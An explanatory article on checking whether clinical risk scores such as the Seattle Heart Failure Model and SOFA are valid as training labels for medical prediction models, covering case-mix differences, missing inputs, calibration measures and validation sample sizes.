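Suppose patients with the same inputs to a risk score have a 10% risk of death if they are not frail and a 30% risk if they are. In a clinic where one in ten of these patients is frail, their average risk is 12%, so a score that doesn't include frailty gives them all 12%. On a ward where half are frail, the average risk is 20%, but the score is still 12%. The same score means a higher risk on the ward because more of these patients are frail, not because being on the ward makes them more likely to die.

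To fix this, the score would need either an input for frailty or a derivation cohort in which frailty was as common as it is on the ward. Adding more patients with very weak hearts to the cohort would not fix it. The University of Washington's list of predictors from PRAISE does not include frailty, kidney function, lung disease or a recent hospital stay.

### Inputs measured during an acute illness

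Even the inputs that the SHFM includes can mean something different on a ward. A low sodium level is often a lasting sign of advanced heart failure in a stable outpatient, but in a newly admitted patient it may partly reflect excess fluid that treatment will remove. An infection can lower the percentage of lymphocytes by raising the number of other white blood cells. Blood pressure can rise during an attack of breathlessness and drop after a dose of medication.

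Symptom class also changes quickly. In Valencia, 83% of patients admitted for acute heart failure were in NYHA class I or II when they left hospital, typically after eight days. Some had probably improved that much, but others may have had few symptoms because they had spent a week in bed and had not yet tried to climb the stairs at home.

The label can therefore depend on when the score is calculated. In the Swedish study, the death rate rose by a factor of about 1.41 with each step up in NYHA class, so two steps roughly double it. If a patient in class IV on admission has an estimated five-year risk of 60%, moving to class II would cut the estimate to about 37% if every other input stayed the same. With a threshold of 50%, the label would change from 1 to 0 within a week. Most of the voice study's higher-risk patients were in class IV.

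A score based on measurements from the worst day of an illness could overestimate long-term risk, while one based on measurements from the day of discharge could underestimate it. Li and colleagues adjusted the Valencia data for symptoms recorded as too mild, but this removed only part of the SHFM's error there, so misjudged symptoms are probably not the main cause.

#### Blood pressure

Blood pressure had no clear relationship with death in Lupón and colleagues' Barcelona outpatients. Systolic pressure averaged 127 both in those who died and in those who survived. But in a Bucharest emergency hospital, Axente, Sinescu and Bazacliu (*Heart failure prognostic model*, 2011) found that lower pressure predicted death. Their coefficient of −0.0219 per unit of pressure means that a pressure 10 points lower went with a death rate about 24% higher (e^0.219 ≈ 1.24).

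This is consistent with low pressure being a stronger warning sign in hospital. However, the Bucharest study had only 101 patients, and the two groups of researchers adjusted for different characteristics. A better test would measure the same patients on the ward and again in the clinic, and compare how well the measurements from each setting predicted their deaths.

Some ward measurements also fall outside the range of the original data. *Derivation and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models for Rapid Risk Stratification* describes 4,351 patients with acute heart failure whose systolic pressure averaged 140, with a standard deviation of 34. If their pressures were roughly normally distributed, about a third were too high or too low for PRAISE. The University of Washington model treats any pressure above 160 as 160, so it scores pressures of 165 and 210 the same.

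### The months around an admission

A recent admission is itself a strong predictor. In *Risk prediction in patients with heart failure with preserved ejection fraction*, Reitsma, Savarese and colleagues (2026) built the LIFE-Preserved score from data on 20,332 Swedish inpatients and outpatients with an ejection fraction of at least 50%. The score predicts hospitalisation for heart failure or death from cardiovascular disease.

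In their model, any past admission for heart failure raised the rate of these events by 38%. An admission in the previous six months roughly doubled that higher rate for the first year. Together, these made the rate about 2.8 times that of a patient with the same other inputs who had never been admitted. Part of this increase comes from readmissions rather than deaths, so it does not directly measure the SHFM's error. For non-cardiovascular death, the combined increase was about 44% in women and 55% in men.

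With these inputs, LIFE-Preserved was well calibrated for both inpatients and outpatients in the registry used to build it. The SHFM gives two patients with the same measurements the same score, even if one left hospital yesterday.

#### When the clock starts

The risk of death is highest just after discharge. Dharmarajan, Hsieh and colleagues (2015, *Trajectories of risk after hospitalization for heart failure, acute myocardial infarction*) followed 972,339 Americans aged 65 or over who had survived a hospital stay for heart failure. Their daily risk of death peaked on the first day after discharge and had halved by day 11. Within a year, 35.8% had died. In *Readmission and mortality in patients ≥70 years with acute myocardial infarction*, deaths among Dutch heart failure patients also peaked in the first week.

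The SHFM's constant death rate does not fit this pattern. A constant daily risk of about 0.12% would produce the same 35.8% mortality over a year, but the actual risk was 0.34% on day 7 and 0.07% on day 365. A constant-rate formula with the correct one-year total would therefore underestimate the risk on day 7 by almost two-thirds and overestimate it at the end of the year.

The measured risk also depends on when follow-up starts. If researchers start at discharge, they leave out patients who die in hospital, who made up 3.9% of the 4,351 patients with acute heart failure. If they enrol patients at a clinic visit several weeks later, they also miss most of the early peak in risk. Follow-up from a voice recording made on the ward starts earlier than either, so the recording's label should cover the rest of the hospital stay and the high-risk weeks after discharge.

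#### Do patients recover, or do the sickest die first?

A group's death rate can fall even if each patient's risk stays the same, because high-risk patients tend to die sooner. Suppose half of a group has a 10% risk of dying each month and the other half has a 1% risk. The average risk is 5.5% in the first month. After a year, most of the high-risk patients have died, and the average risk among the survivors is 3.2%.

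Cook, Greene and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Temporal Changes in Postdischarge Mortality Risk after Hospitalization for Heart Failure* (2016), using data from 3,993 patients in a drug trial. The predicted death rate fell from 15.9 per 100 patient-years just after discharge to 12.8 at 90 days, then rose steadily. They concluded that an individual patient's risk rises temporarily around an admission, but that differences between patients matter much more.

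Risk fell by only about a fifth in Cook and colleagues' trial, whereas Li and colleagues found that recently discharged older patients died at twice the rate of outpatients in the first six months. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first is a change over time within a trial and the second is a difference between two groups of patients. Still, the trial results suggest that some of the higher death rate in Valencia came from lasting differences between the patients, such as frailty, rather than from the admission itself.

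#### Can a hospital stay cause some of the risk?

Krumholz (2013), in *Post-Hospital Syndrome*, proposed that hospital stays leave patients temporarily vulnerable to many kinds of illness. Patients sleep badly, miss meals, lie in bed for days and take sedatives, all of which can weaken someone who is already ill. Krumholz noted that only 37% of heart failure patients who return to hospital within 30 days do so because of heart failure. The severity of the original illness is also a poor predictor of who will have problems soon after discharge.

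These facts fit the theory but do not prove it, because older patients often have several illnesses and might return with a different one even if the hospital had done them no harm. Krumholz called for research to test the idea.

A survey of 660 people in the UK about a hospital stay in the past year offers limited support (Ford, Lawton and colleagues, 2026, *In-hospital psychological stress and post-hospital outcomes*). Stress in hospital accounted for about 14% of the variation in how vulnerable people felt afterwards, but only 4% of the variation in problems such as falls and infections, and 2% of the variation in how long people took to return to their usual activities.

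The researchers did not measure how ill the participants had been, and sicker patients may have had both more stress and a slower recovery. Older people also reported less stress, whereas excess mortality in Valencia rose with age. Psychological stress alone is therefore unlikely to explain the Valencia pattern, although bed rest and poor nutrition may well do more harm to older patients.

Cook and colleagues' results point to another cause. Patients' predicted risk rose during the 90 days before a readmission, so part of the danger was there before the new hospital stay began. Recently admitted patients are known to be at higher risk, but how much of that risk the hospital causes remains uncertain. This matters little to a developer choosing labels, because the SHFM leaves out the extra risk whatever its cause.

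### Deaths from other causes

The SHFM predicts death from any cause, but many of its inputs mainly describe the heart. If more patients on a ward die of lung disease, cancer or infection, those inputs will explain less of the risk.

In Reitsma and colleagues' data, the rate of death from non-cardiovascular causes varied widely between groups of patients. It was 25 and 29 per 1,000 person-years in the two trials they used to test LIFE-Preserved, and 137 in an English cohort whose members had all been in hospital with heart failure at some point. The English patients were older, with a median age of 79 rather than 73 or 74, and more than twice as many had chronic obstructive lung disease. A Polish registry with younger patients had a rate of 19, lower than in either trial.

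Chronic obstructive lung disease roughly doubled the rate of non-cardiovascular death in women and raised it by 76% in men. A score that doesn't include the disease will miss some of that risk.

The mix of causes can also change what an existing input means. Among women, ischaemic heart disease (blocked coronary arteries) went with a 20% higher rate of heart failure hospitalisation or cardiovascular death, but a 14% lower rate of death from other causes. Suppose, for illustration, that the 20% figure applied to cardiovascular deaths alone. If 80% of deaths among women without the disease were cardiovascular, having it would raise their overall death rate by 13%:

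0.8 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 0.86 ≈ 1.13

If only 40% were cardiovascular, the two effects would cancel out:

0.4 × 1.20 + 0.6 × 0.86 ≈ 1.00

The SHFM gives ischaemic heart disease the same weight in both situations. This may have contributed to its errors in hospital patients, but Li and colleagues counted deaths from all causes together, so their results can't show how much.

### Scores that go out of date

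The link between a score and a patient's risk can also change over time, as doctors adopt new treatments. This affects labels based on SOFA, the organ failure score used to define sepsis. Its developers agreed on the score at a meeting in 1994 and published it in 1996. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* explains that they based its grades on expert consensus and meant them to describe organ failure, not to predict death.

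SOFA grades for some organs depend partly on the treatment the patient receives. According to *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?*, doctors have replaced low-dose dopamine with drugs such as norepinephrine and vasopressin since SOFA was introduced, and now make more use of breathing support without a tube in the windpipe. Two equally ill patients could get different grades because their doctors chose different treatments.

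An international group introduced a revised version, SOFA-2, in 2025. It adds newer drugs and devices, moves some thresholds to match mortality more closely, and allows substitutes for unavailable measurements. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that it ranks patients only slightly better than the original, with an AUC for mortality of 0.79 compared with 0.77. But many individual scores changed. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* reports that 11% of patients score higher than before, while others score lower.

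Those changes matter for sepsis models because the standard definition requires a rise of at least two SOFA points. If a hospital switched to SOFA-2, an infected patient whose score rose by one point under the original SOFA but by two under SOFA-2 would gain a sepsis label without being any sicker. A model trained on the old labels would be wrong about that patient, even if it had learned the original definition perfectly.

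The score's age is a less convincing explanation for the SHFM's errors in hospital. Better treatment usually makes an old score overestimate risk, but the SHFM underestimated it in Sweden and Valencia. Newer drugs may even have made the underestimate look smaller by keeping some of the hospital patients alive.

A new score can be out of date as soon as it appears. Reitsma and colleagues published LIFE-Preserved in March 2026, but fewer than 1% of the patients in the Swedish registry they built it on took an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. In a trial of one of these drugs, the score predicted 55% more events than occurred in women and 31% more in men. The drug was probably not the whole reason, because once the researchers allowed for its effect, calibration was similar in patients who took it and those who took a placebo. The trial's participants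 may also have been healthier than the registry patients.

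## Checks that can be made before outcomes are known

Developers who use score labels usually have no outcome data, so they can't calculate an O/E ratio. They can still compare the score's original patients with their own, check how they computed the score, and see whether a second score agrees with it. These checks take days rather than years and can uncover serious errors in the labels. But they can't show that the labels are right, because two groups of patients with the same inputs and scores may die at different rates.

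### Where the score came from and where it is going

A developer can start by writing down the score's origins beside its intended use. For the SHFM labels in the voice study, the comparison looks like this:

| | SHFM | Voice study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Trial participants with severe symptoms and an ejection fraction below 30% | Patients with acute decompensated heart failure and an ejection fraction below 40% |
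| Setting | Clinic and trial visits | Hospital ward |
| Outcome | Death | Death |
| Time horizon | One, two and three years | Five years |
| Period | Early 1990s | Summer 2023 |

Only the outcome matches. Researchers often leave this kind of comparison vague. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* examined 90 publications that tested prediction models and found that about a third of the quantities the studies set out to estimate were only vaguely defined.

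Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, offer a more structured way to do it. Their checklist covers prediction models in healthcare, whether they use traditional statistics or machine learning. A reviewer first states the intended use, including the population, outcome, timing and setting. The reviewer then rates three concerns about applicability as low, high or unclear:

- **Participants:** the patients or data sources may not match the intended use.
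- **Predictors:** researchers may have defined, processed or timed the inputs differently.
- **Outcome:** the outcome, or the time at which researchers assessed it, may be different.

These ratings do not measure the model's quality. Moons and colleagues point out that a model can be well built for its developers' purpose and still raise high concern when someone else uses it for a different one. The SHFM is an example when it is used on a hospital ward.

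A model trained on a score needs two of these assessments, one of the model and one of the score. A reviewer who assessed only the voice model would have little concern about the participants, because the researchers trained it on hospital patients and intended it for hospital patients. The reviewer would find the mismatch in participants only by assessing the SHFM too. The main concern with the voice model itself is the outcome, because its label is an SHFM estimate rather than death.

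The checklist also includes the question of whether researchers determined the outcome without using the predictors. If the answer is no, some predictors may be defining features of the outcome, which a developer can then confirm with Hagmann and colleagues' test.

The ratings don't measure the size of an error, so labels rated a "high" concern could be off by 2 percentage points or by 20. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?* includes a slightly more specific rubric, written for studies of brain injury. It classes two populations as "moderately related" if the setting differs, and "distantly related" if the inclusion criteria or the timing of the outcome differ. By that standard, the SHFM's original population and the voice study's population are distantly related.

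### Computing the score as its developers intended

Even a suitable score gives poor labels if the records lack its inputs. Ahmad, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of Risk Models to Predict Mortality Risk*, tried to compute the SHFM, MAGGIC and MARKER-HF scores from the electronic records of 9,231 outpatients with heart failure in an American health system. MARKER-HF is a machine learning model that predicts death within a year from diastolic blood pressure and seven blood tests.

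| | MARKER-HF | SHFM | MAGGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, by the researchers' count | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Inputs that needed extra processing | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Inputs missing for every patient | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Missing inputs the researchers allowed | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Patients within that limit | 81% | 82% | 94% |
| AUC for death within a year | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The extra processing included working out diuretic doses from prescriptions and using software to find the ejection fraction in doctors' notes. NYHA class appeared in only a few notes, so the researchers gave every patient a class of 2.5.

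The three scores still ranked patients about equally well, so missing inputs don't necessarily ruin a score's discrimination. Ahmad and colleagues also describe the calibration of all three as good, but their other figures raise some doubt. The SHFM scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.7. If they were roughly normally distributed, the average predicted risk was about 12%, but 19% of the patients died. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers left out people who had no recorded death and no visit after the first year. Many of these people were probably alive, so excluding them would raise the death rate among the rest.

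#### How one missing input changes a label

The effect on a yes-or-no label can be large. The reference website Medical Algorithms lists the SHFM's weights. Each step up in NYHA class adds 0.47 to the score, which multiplies the predicted death rate by about 1.6 (e^0.47). The five-year risk is

1 − exp(−0.0405 × 5 × e^score)

It passes 50% at a score of about 1.23. The table shows one patient with only the NYHA class changed.

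| NYHA class entered | Score | Five-year risk | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 0.63 | 32% | 0 |
| 2.5 (substituted for a missing value) | 0.87 | 38% | 0 |
| III | 1.10 | 46% | 0 |
| IV | 1.57 | 62% | 1 |

If this patient is really in class IV, substituting 2.5 changes the label from 1 to 0. The same change happens to every class IV patient whose correctly computed five-year risk is between 50% and about 75%. Since class IV was common among the voice study's higher-risk patients, repeating that study with records that lack NYHA class could lose many of the positive labels. This error is in addition to any error in the SHFM itself.

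*Use of Risk Models to Predict Death in the Next Year* shows in real data how the value assumed for a missing input can change predicted risk. NYHA class was missing for all 10,930 outpatients, uric acid for 97% and the lymphocyte percentage for 77%. The Seattle Heart Failure Model (SHFM) predicted a one-year risk of death above 50% for 13 patients when the researchers assumed that everyone was in class III, and for 96 when they assumed class IV.

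A developer can test whether missing inputs could change any label computed from a risk score. For each missing input, the developer computes the label with a low plausible value and with a high one, then counts the patients whose labels change. The developer can leave these patients out, because their labels depend on a guess, or report results with and without them.

#### Mistakes in the formula

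People can also make mistakes when copying the formula. According to Medical Algorithms, a systolic pressure below 160 lowers the SHFM score by 0.13125 for every 10 points of pressure, while a pressure of 160 or more does not change the score. Taken literally, this means that a pressure of 158 lowers the score by 2.07 and a pressure of 162 leaves it unchanged, so a four-point rise multiplies the predicted death rate by about eight. A patient's predicted five-year risk would rise from 20% to 83%.

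This is almost certainly a mistake in the listing, because the SHFM calculator on QxMD, a medical reference website, treats any pressure above 160 as 160, which avoids the jump. But a developer who programmed the listed version would give far too high a score to everyone with a pressure of 160 or more. That would include more than a quarter of the group of 4,351 patients with acute heart failure, whose pressure averaged 140. Running a few invented patients, including some with extreme values, through the developer's code and the official calculator would catch the error in minutes.

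### Comparing the patients

Once the score is computed correctly, the developer can check how many patients have inputs outside the range of the source data. For example, the SHFM's derivation cohort included nobody with an ejection fraction of 30% or more, but the formula still produces a prediction for such patients. With the listed weights, raising the ejection fraction from 20% to 60% lowers the predicted death rate by only about 9%. That estimate may be right, but the original data can't confirm it because everyone in the cohort had a weak heart.

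A range check looks at one input at a time, so it misses unusual combinations. A low sodium level and an age of 45 may both be common in the source data but rarely occur together. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, proposed a test that uses all the inputs at once. It relies on a membership model, a classifier that predicts which population a patient came from:

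1. Combine the source and target patients in one dataset, and mark each source patient 1 and each target patient 0.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts this mark from the score's inputs.
3. Calculate the AUC, preferably on patients whose data the developer did not use to fit the regression.

A high AUC here is a warning that the two groups differ. An AUC near 1 means that they barely overlap, while one near 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell them apart, so their case mix is similar, at least for those inputs. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* used the method in the same way. Debray and colleagues also include the outcome among the inputs, but developers without outcome data have to leave it out.

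#### Similar patients, wrong risks

Debray and colleagues tried the method on a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, which they built on 1,295 primary care patients and applied to three other groups. In the last column, 1 means the predicted risks were right on average, and a lower number means they were too high.

| Group | Membership AUC | AUC for clots | Actual odds of a clot divided by predicted odds |
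|---|---|---|---|
| 791 primary care patients | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 1,028 primary care patients | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 1,756 secondary care patients | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.90 |

The first group was almost indistinguishable from the source patients, but the model clearly overestimated its risk. Only 16% of the group had a clot, compared with 22% of the source patients. The second group was the easiest to tell apart from the source patients, yet the model predicted its average risk almost exactly. Three groups are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that membership AUC, whether low or high, is not enough to determine whether the labels are accurate.

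#### When only published averages are available

Most developers can't get the source patients' records. Debray and colleagues explain that a developer can estimate a membership model from only the averages and covariances of the inputs (covariances measure how the inputs vary together). If nobody has published the covariances, a developer can borrow them from the target patients and use them to generate artificial source patients. This tends to hide subtle differences between the groups, because it assumes that the inputs are related in the same way in both.

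Sometimes a single published percentage is enough. If a characteristic is present in a proportion *p* of source patients and *q* of target patients, a classifier that uses only that characteristic has an AUC of

½ + |*p* − *q*| / 2

All the PRAISE participants were in NYHA class III or IV, compared with 17% of the Valencia patients at discharge. A classifier that used only this difference to tell the two groups apart would have an AUC of about 0.92, and the best classifier with more inputs would do at least as well. Symptoms ease during a hospital stay, so the AUC might have been lower if NYHA class had been recorded on the day of admission. No PRAISE participant took beta-blockers, while 65% of the Valencia patients did, and this difference alone gives an AUC of about 0.83.

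#### Finding individual patients the score may not fit

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, argue that logistic regression is too simple for telling source patients from target patients because it can separate them only with a straight boundary. Suppose the source patients all have systolic pressures between 110 and 130, with an average of 120, while half the target patients have a pressure of 90 and half have 150. Both groups have the same average, so a logistic regression on pressure would have an AUC of about 0.5, even though the groups' pressures don't overlap.

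Instead, they suggest using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. An autoencoder trained only on source patients reconstructs data accurately for similar patients but badly for unfamiliar ones, so the size of the error shows how unusual each new patient is. Researchers who develop a score could train an autoencoder once and share it without releasing anyone's records.

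Azizmalayeri and colleagues studied 10,693 patients who had received a new heart valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They built a model to predict 30-day mortality using data from four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital had been the test site. At every hospital, the model's errors were larger for the most unusual patients.

Some of that difference may reflect how sick the patients were rather than how good the predictions were. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival). Even a perfectly calibrated prediction has an expected Brier score of about 0.03 for a patient with a 3% risk and 0.09 for a patient with a 10% risk. If the unusual patients were also sicker, their average score would be worse even if the model's predictions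 were equally well calibrated for them.

The researchers also reweighted the patients at each test hospital to resemble those at the other four. Before reweighting, the model had done worse at four of the five hospitals than in its internal test. Reweighting reduced or removed the gap at three of these four, which suggests that case mix had caused most of it. A clear gap remained at the fourth, perhaps because the model had fitted its training data too closely or because the link between the inputs and death was different there. The researchers could measure these gaps only because they knew which patients had died.

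### Comparing the score with a second score

A developer can also compute a second score, ideally one built on hospital patients, and compare the two scores' average predicted risks for the same patients. If both scores predict the same outcome over the same period and their averages differ by *d* percentage points, at least one average must be wrong by *d*/2 points or more. Developers can draw few other firm conclusions about calibration without outcome data.

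The same arithmetic applies to the American outpatients, although MAGGIC isn't an inpatient score. The SHFM's average prediction was 9.7% and MAGGIC's was 17.5%. These are 7.8 points apart, so at least one was off by 3.9 points or more. Later comparison with the recorded deaths found that the SHFM's prediction was 6.2 points too low and MAGGIC's was 1.6 points too high.

The gap affects the labels too. *Use of Risk Models to Predict Death in the Next Year* reports the sensitivity and specificity of both scores at a one-year risk of 20%. These figures imply that, of the 9,282 patients with a known outcome, the SHFM would label about 870 as higher-risk and MAGGIC about 4,115. The two scores would therefore label at least 3,245 patients (35%) differently. A developer could find this disagreement without outcome data, but would need that data to tell which score was more accurate.

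#### Studying the patients on whom the scores disagree

When two scores disagree, their inputs can suggest which one is wrong. For example, an inpatient score might put a group of patients at high risk mainly because of poor kidney function, while the SHFM puts them at low risk. The SHFM doesn't include kidney function, so its estimate is probably too low. But if the inpatient score is high because somebody entered a blood test in the wrong units, the SHFM may be more accurate. A doctor who reads the records of 20 or 30 such patients could learn a good deal about the labels.

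Two scores that use different inputs can both be right on average and still give the same patient different risks, so disagreement about one patient doesn't prove that either score is badly calibrated.

Inpatient scores also tend to cover shorter periods. In cancer care, Mirallas, Martin-Cullell and colleagues built the PROMISE score (*Development of a prognostic model to predict 90-day mortality*, 2024) to predict death within 90 days in patients with metastatic cancer who had an unplanned hospital stay. They built it because most of the established risk factors came from outpatients. A developer can't compare a 90-day risk directly with a five-year one, but can still look for patients who rank near the top on one score and near the bottom on the other.

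A group's average five-year risk of death can't be lower than its average one-year risk, because everyone who dies within a year also dies within five. If an inpatient score gives a group an average one-year risk of 45% and the SHFM gives the same group an average five-year risk of 40%, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

Agreement is much weaker evidence. If neither score measures frailty, both may underestimate the risk of frail patients by a similar amount.

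### Why no check without outcomes can clear a score

Two hypothetical hospitals, A and B, have 1,000 patients each. In both, 500 patients have a score of 20% and 500 have a score of 40%, and all other recorded information has the same distribution. At hospital A the scores are correct, so 300 patients die on average. At hospital B the true risks are 35% and 60%, as in the earlier cohort of 1,000 inpatients, so 475 die on average.

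Now take any check that uses only the patients' inputs, their scores and the source data, and that either clears the score or rejects it. The data look the same at both hospitals, so the check has the same probability *q* of clearing the score at each. Clearing it is right at hospital A and wrong at hospital B, so the check gives the right answer with these probabilities:

- hospital A: *q*
- hospital B: 1 − *q*

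A check's chances of being right at hospital A and at hospital B add up to 1, so no check can be right more than half the time at both. A check that always clears the score at hospital A, where the score is accurate, will also always clear it at hospital B, where it is inaccurate.

The proof covers any method that doesn't use outcomes, including membership models, autoencoders, second scores and methods not yet invented. Collecting data from more patients doesn't help, because the extra data would also look the same at both hospitals. Li and Cai's proof about unlabelled data uses a similar argument.

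Without outcome data, a developer can conclude that a score will be accurate in the target population only by assuming that the link between patients' inputs and their risk of death is the same there as in the source population. Under that assumption, a score that was accurate for every combination of inputs in the source population will also be accurate in the target population, provided that the source data included similar patients. Comparing case mix would then be enough. But data without outcomes can't test the assumption, and the Valencia results are evidence against it for the SHFM in hospital patients.

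## Testing the score and the model against outcomes

Once researchers know which patients died, they can measure the errors that earlier checks could only hint at. They need to test both the score and the model trained on it, because a model's predictions can be wrong even when its labels are right. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the target patients and the moment at which the prediction starts.
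2. Find out what happened to each patient over the whole period the prediction covers.
3. Compare the score's predictions with the outcomes.
4. Compare the model's predictions with the same outcomes.
5. Compare the two sets of errors.

Testing the score first can save a lot of work, because if the score fails, researchers find out before training a model on it. The test doesn't require voice recordings or photographs, so they can use any hospital database that holds the score's inputs and the dates of death.

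### The patients and the starting time

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing a model on patients and in a setting that match those where doctors will use it, with inputs measured at or before the moment of prediction. For a voice test on a heart failure ward, the right group is everyone admitted with acute heart failure who could take the test, and follow-up starts on the day of the recording. The score's inputs should also come from that day, because a patient's symptom class can change within a week.

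Researchers should apply the score exactly as published. If they first refit it to the new patients, they are testing a different formula. They should also test the model on patients it was not trained on. If researchers learned which of the 29 patients in the voice study had died, a fair test of the voice model would have to use the prediction made for each patient when that patient was left out of training.

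### Patients lost to follow-up

Some patients move away or stop attending before the follow-up period ends, so nobody knows whether they survived it. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 patients for a year. In the first six months, 150 die. Then 200 of the survivors move away, and 65 of the remaining 650 die in the second six months.

| Treatment of the 200 lost patients | One-year mortality |
|---|---|
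| Leave them out | 26.9% |
| Count them as survivors | 21.5% |
| Use the Kaplan–Meier method | 23.5% |

The Kaplan–Meier method includes each patient for as long as they were followed. Here, 85% survived the first six months and 90% of those still under observation survived the next six, so one-year survival was 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%, and mortality was 23.5%. If a score had predicted that mortality, the O/E ratio would be 1.14 with the lost patients left out and 0.91 with them counted as survivors.

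The method assumes that the lost patients died at the same rate as those who stayed. If people stopped attending because they were too ill to travel, the true mortality was higher. The data can't show whether this happened, but mortality must lie between 21.5%, if all 200 lost patients survived, and 41.5%, if all of them died. Linking patient records to a national death register usually removes most of the uncertainty.

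Some measures need a value for each patient, not just a total. One solution gives extra weight to the patients who stayed. In this example, each of the 650 would count as 850/650, or about 1.3 patients, in the second half of the year. Riley and colleagues also describe pseudo-observations, which replace each patient's outcome with a number based on how much the Kaplan–Meier estimate changes when that patient is left out.

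A patient who dies of cancer or another cause can no longer be admitted for heart failure, so researchers who count that patient as lost to follow-up will overestimate the risk of admission. The SHFM avoids this problem because it predicts death from any cause.

### Calibration intercept and slope

Besides the O/E ratio, researchers use two measures of calibration based on the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

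logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Researchers fit two logistic regressions to the validation data. The calibration intercept is *a* in the first equation, and the calibration slope is β in the second:

logit(actual risk) = *a* + logit(predicted risk)

logit(actual risk) = α + β × logit(predicted risk)

The ideal intercept is 0, and a positive value means the predictions are too low on average. The ideal slope is 1. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

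In the earlier cohort of 1,000 inpatients, the score predicted risks of 20% and 40% for two groups whose true risks were 35% and 60%. Its calibration intercept is about 0.79, so the true odds of death are roughly 2.2 times the predicted odds (e^0.79). The slope is 1.04, close to the ideal value of 1, so nearly all of the error is in the overall level of risk, which is the easiest kind to correct by recalibration.

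Two of Riley and colleagues' examples show why researchers need more than one measure. A model that predicted death after a heart attack had an O/E ratio of 1.01 in 38,642 patients, but its calibration slope was 0.72. A model that predicted the return of breast cancer had a slope of 1.10, close to ideal, but its O/E ratio was 1.27.

### Calibration curves

A calibration curve plots actual risk (vertical axis) against predicted risk (horizontal axis) to show where the errors are. Researchers estimate the actual risk by fitting a smooth line to the individual outcomes. If the predictions are perfectly calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, the predictions are too low.

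The heart attack model's predictions were accurate up to about 15% and too high above 20%. Researchers often divide patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plot only each group's average, which would have hidden much of this error. Nine of the groups had predictions below 20% and the tenth averaged about 40%, so the plot would have had no points above 40%, where the errors were largest.

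How much such errors matter depends on how people use the predictions. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 10%, it makes little difference whether a patient's risk is 50% or 70%. A developer who makes yes-or-no labels should check where the curve reaches the threshold. For five-year risk in the Swedish hospital patients, the curve would reach 50% at an SHFM estimate of about 35%.

Researchers sometimes replace the curve with a significance test, usually the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Van Calster and colleagues call this outdated. The test can easily miss a serious error in a small study, and it can find a trivial error significant in a very large one. The p-value also doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

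### How many patients the test needs

The number of deaths varies by chance, so the O/E ratio is uncertain. If φ is the event rate and *n* is the number of patients, the standard error (SE) of ln(O/E) is approximately

SE = √((1 − φ) / (*n*φ))

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*. Rearranging it gives the number of patients needed:

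*n* = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

The table uses an event rate of 22.7%, the one-year mortality of the Swedish hospital patients. The last two columns show the expected 95% confidence interval for each of two possible O/E ratios.

| SE | Patients | Expected deaths | Interval if O/E is 1.2 | Interval if O/E is 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 341 | 77 | 0.99 to 1.46 | 1.73 to 2.55 |
| 0.05 | 1,362 | 309 | 1.09 to 1.32 | 1.90 to 2.32 |

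A study of 341 patients would be large enough to detect an error like the one in the Swedish hospital patients (O/E ratio 2.1), but could miss one like the error in the clinic patients (O/E ratio 1.2). Halving the standard error takes four times as many patients. With 29 patients, as in the voice study, the interval for an O/E ratio of 2.1 would run from roughly 1.1 to 4.1.

The formula agrees with a worked example in Riley, Snell and colleagues' *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (2024). They wanted a confidence interval 0.22 wide around an O/E ratio of 1, for a covid-19 model with an event rate of 43%. Both their calculation and the formula give 423 patients. (The computer command printed with the example has a width of 0.12, which would require about 1,417 patients, so it seems to be a misprint.)

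Estimating other measures can require more patients than estimating the O/E ratio. In the same example, estimating the AUC required 347 patients and estimating the calibration slope required 949. Riley and colleagues recommend using the largest number, so neither 341 nor 1,362 is automatically enough for a full validation of the SHFM. They also advise recruiting extra patients to allow for missing data. If 5% of patients will have no usable outcome or prediction, a study that needs 949 should recruit 999.

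Many researchers use a rule of thumb instead. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. At a mortality of 22.7%, that means about 440 or 880 patients, respectively. Riley and colleagues consider such rules a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predictions vary. In their covid-19 example, estimating the slope required 408 events.

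A study of repeat fractures shows how the rule can mislead. Shi, Sapbamrer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures*, tested their model on 140 patients, 90 of whom had another fracture, and judged this close enough to 100 events for a robust assessment. But the AUC at three years was 0.803 with a confidence interval of 0.467 to 1.000, which ranges from slightly worse than chance to perfect.

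All of these calculations require a guess about the event rate and the model's performance, which the study is meant to measure. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore propose a method that uses a range of plausible values. It can also estimate how much a larger study would improve treatment decisions. In their covid-19 example, choosing the study size on that basis required considerably fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely.

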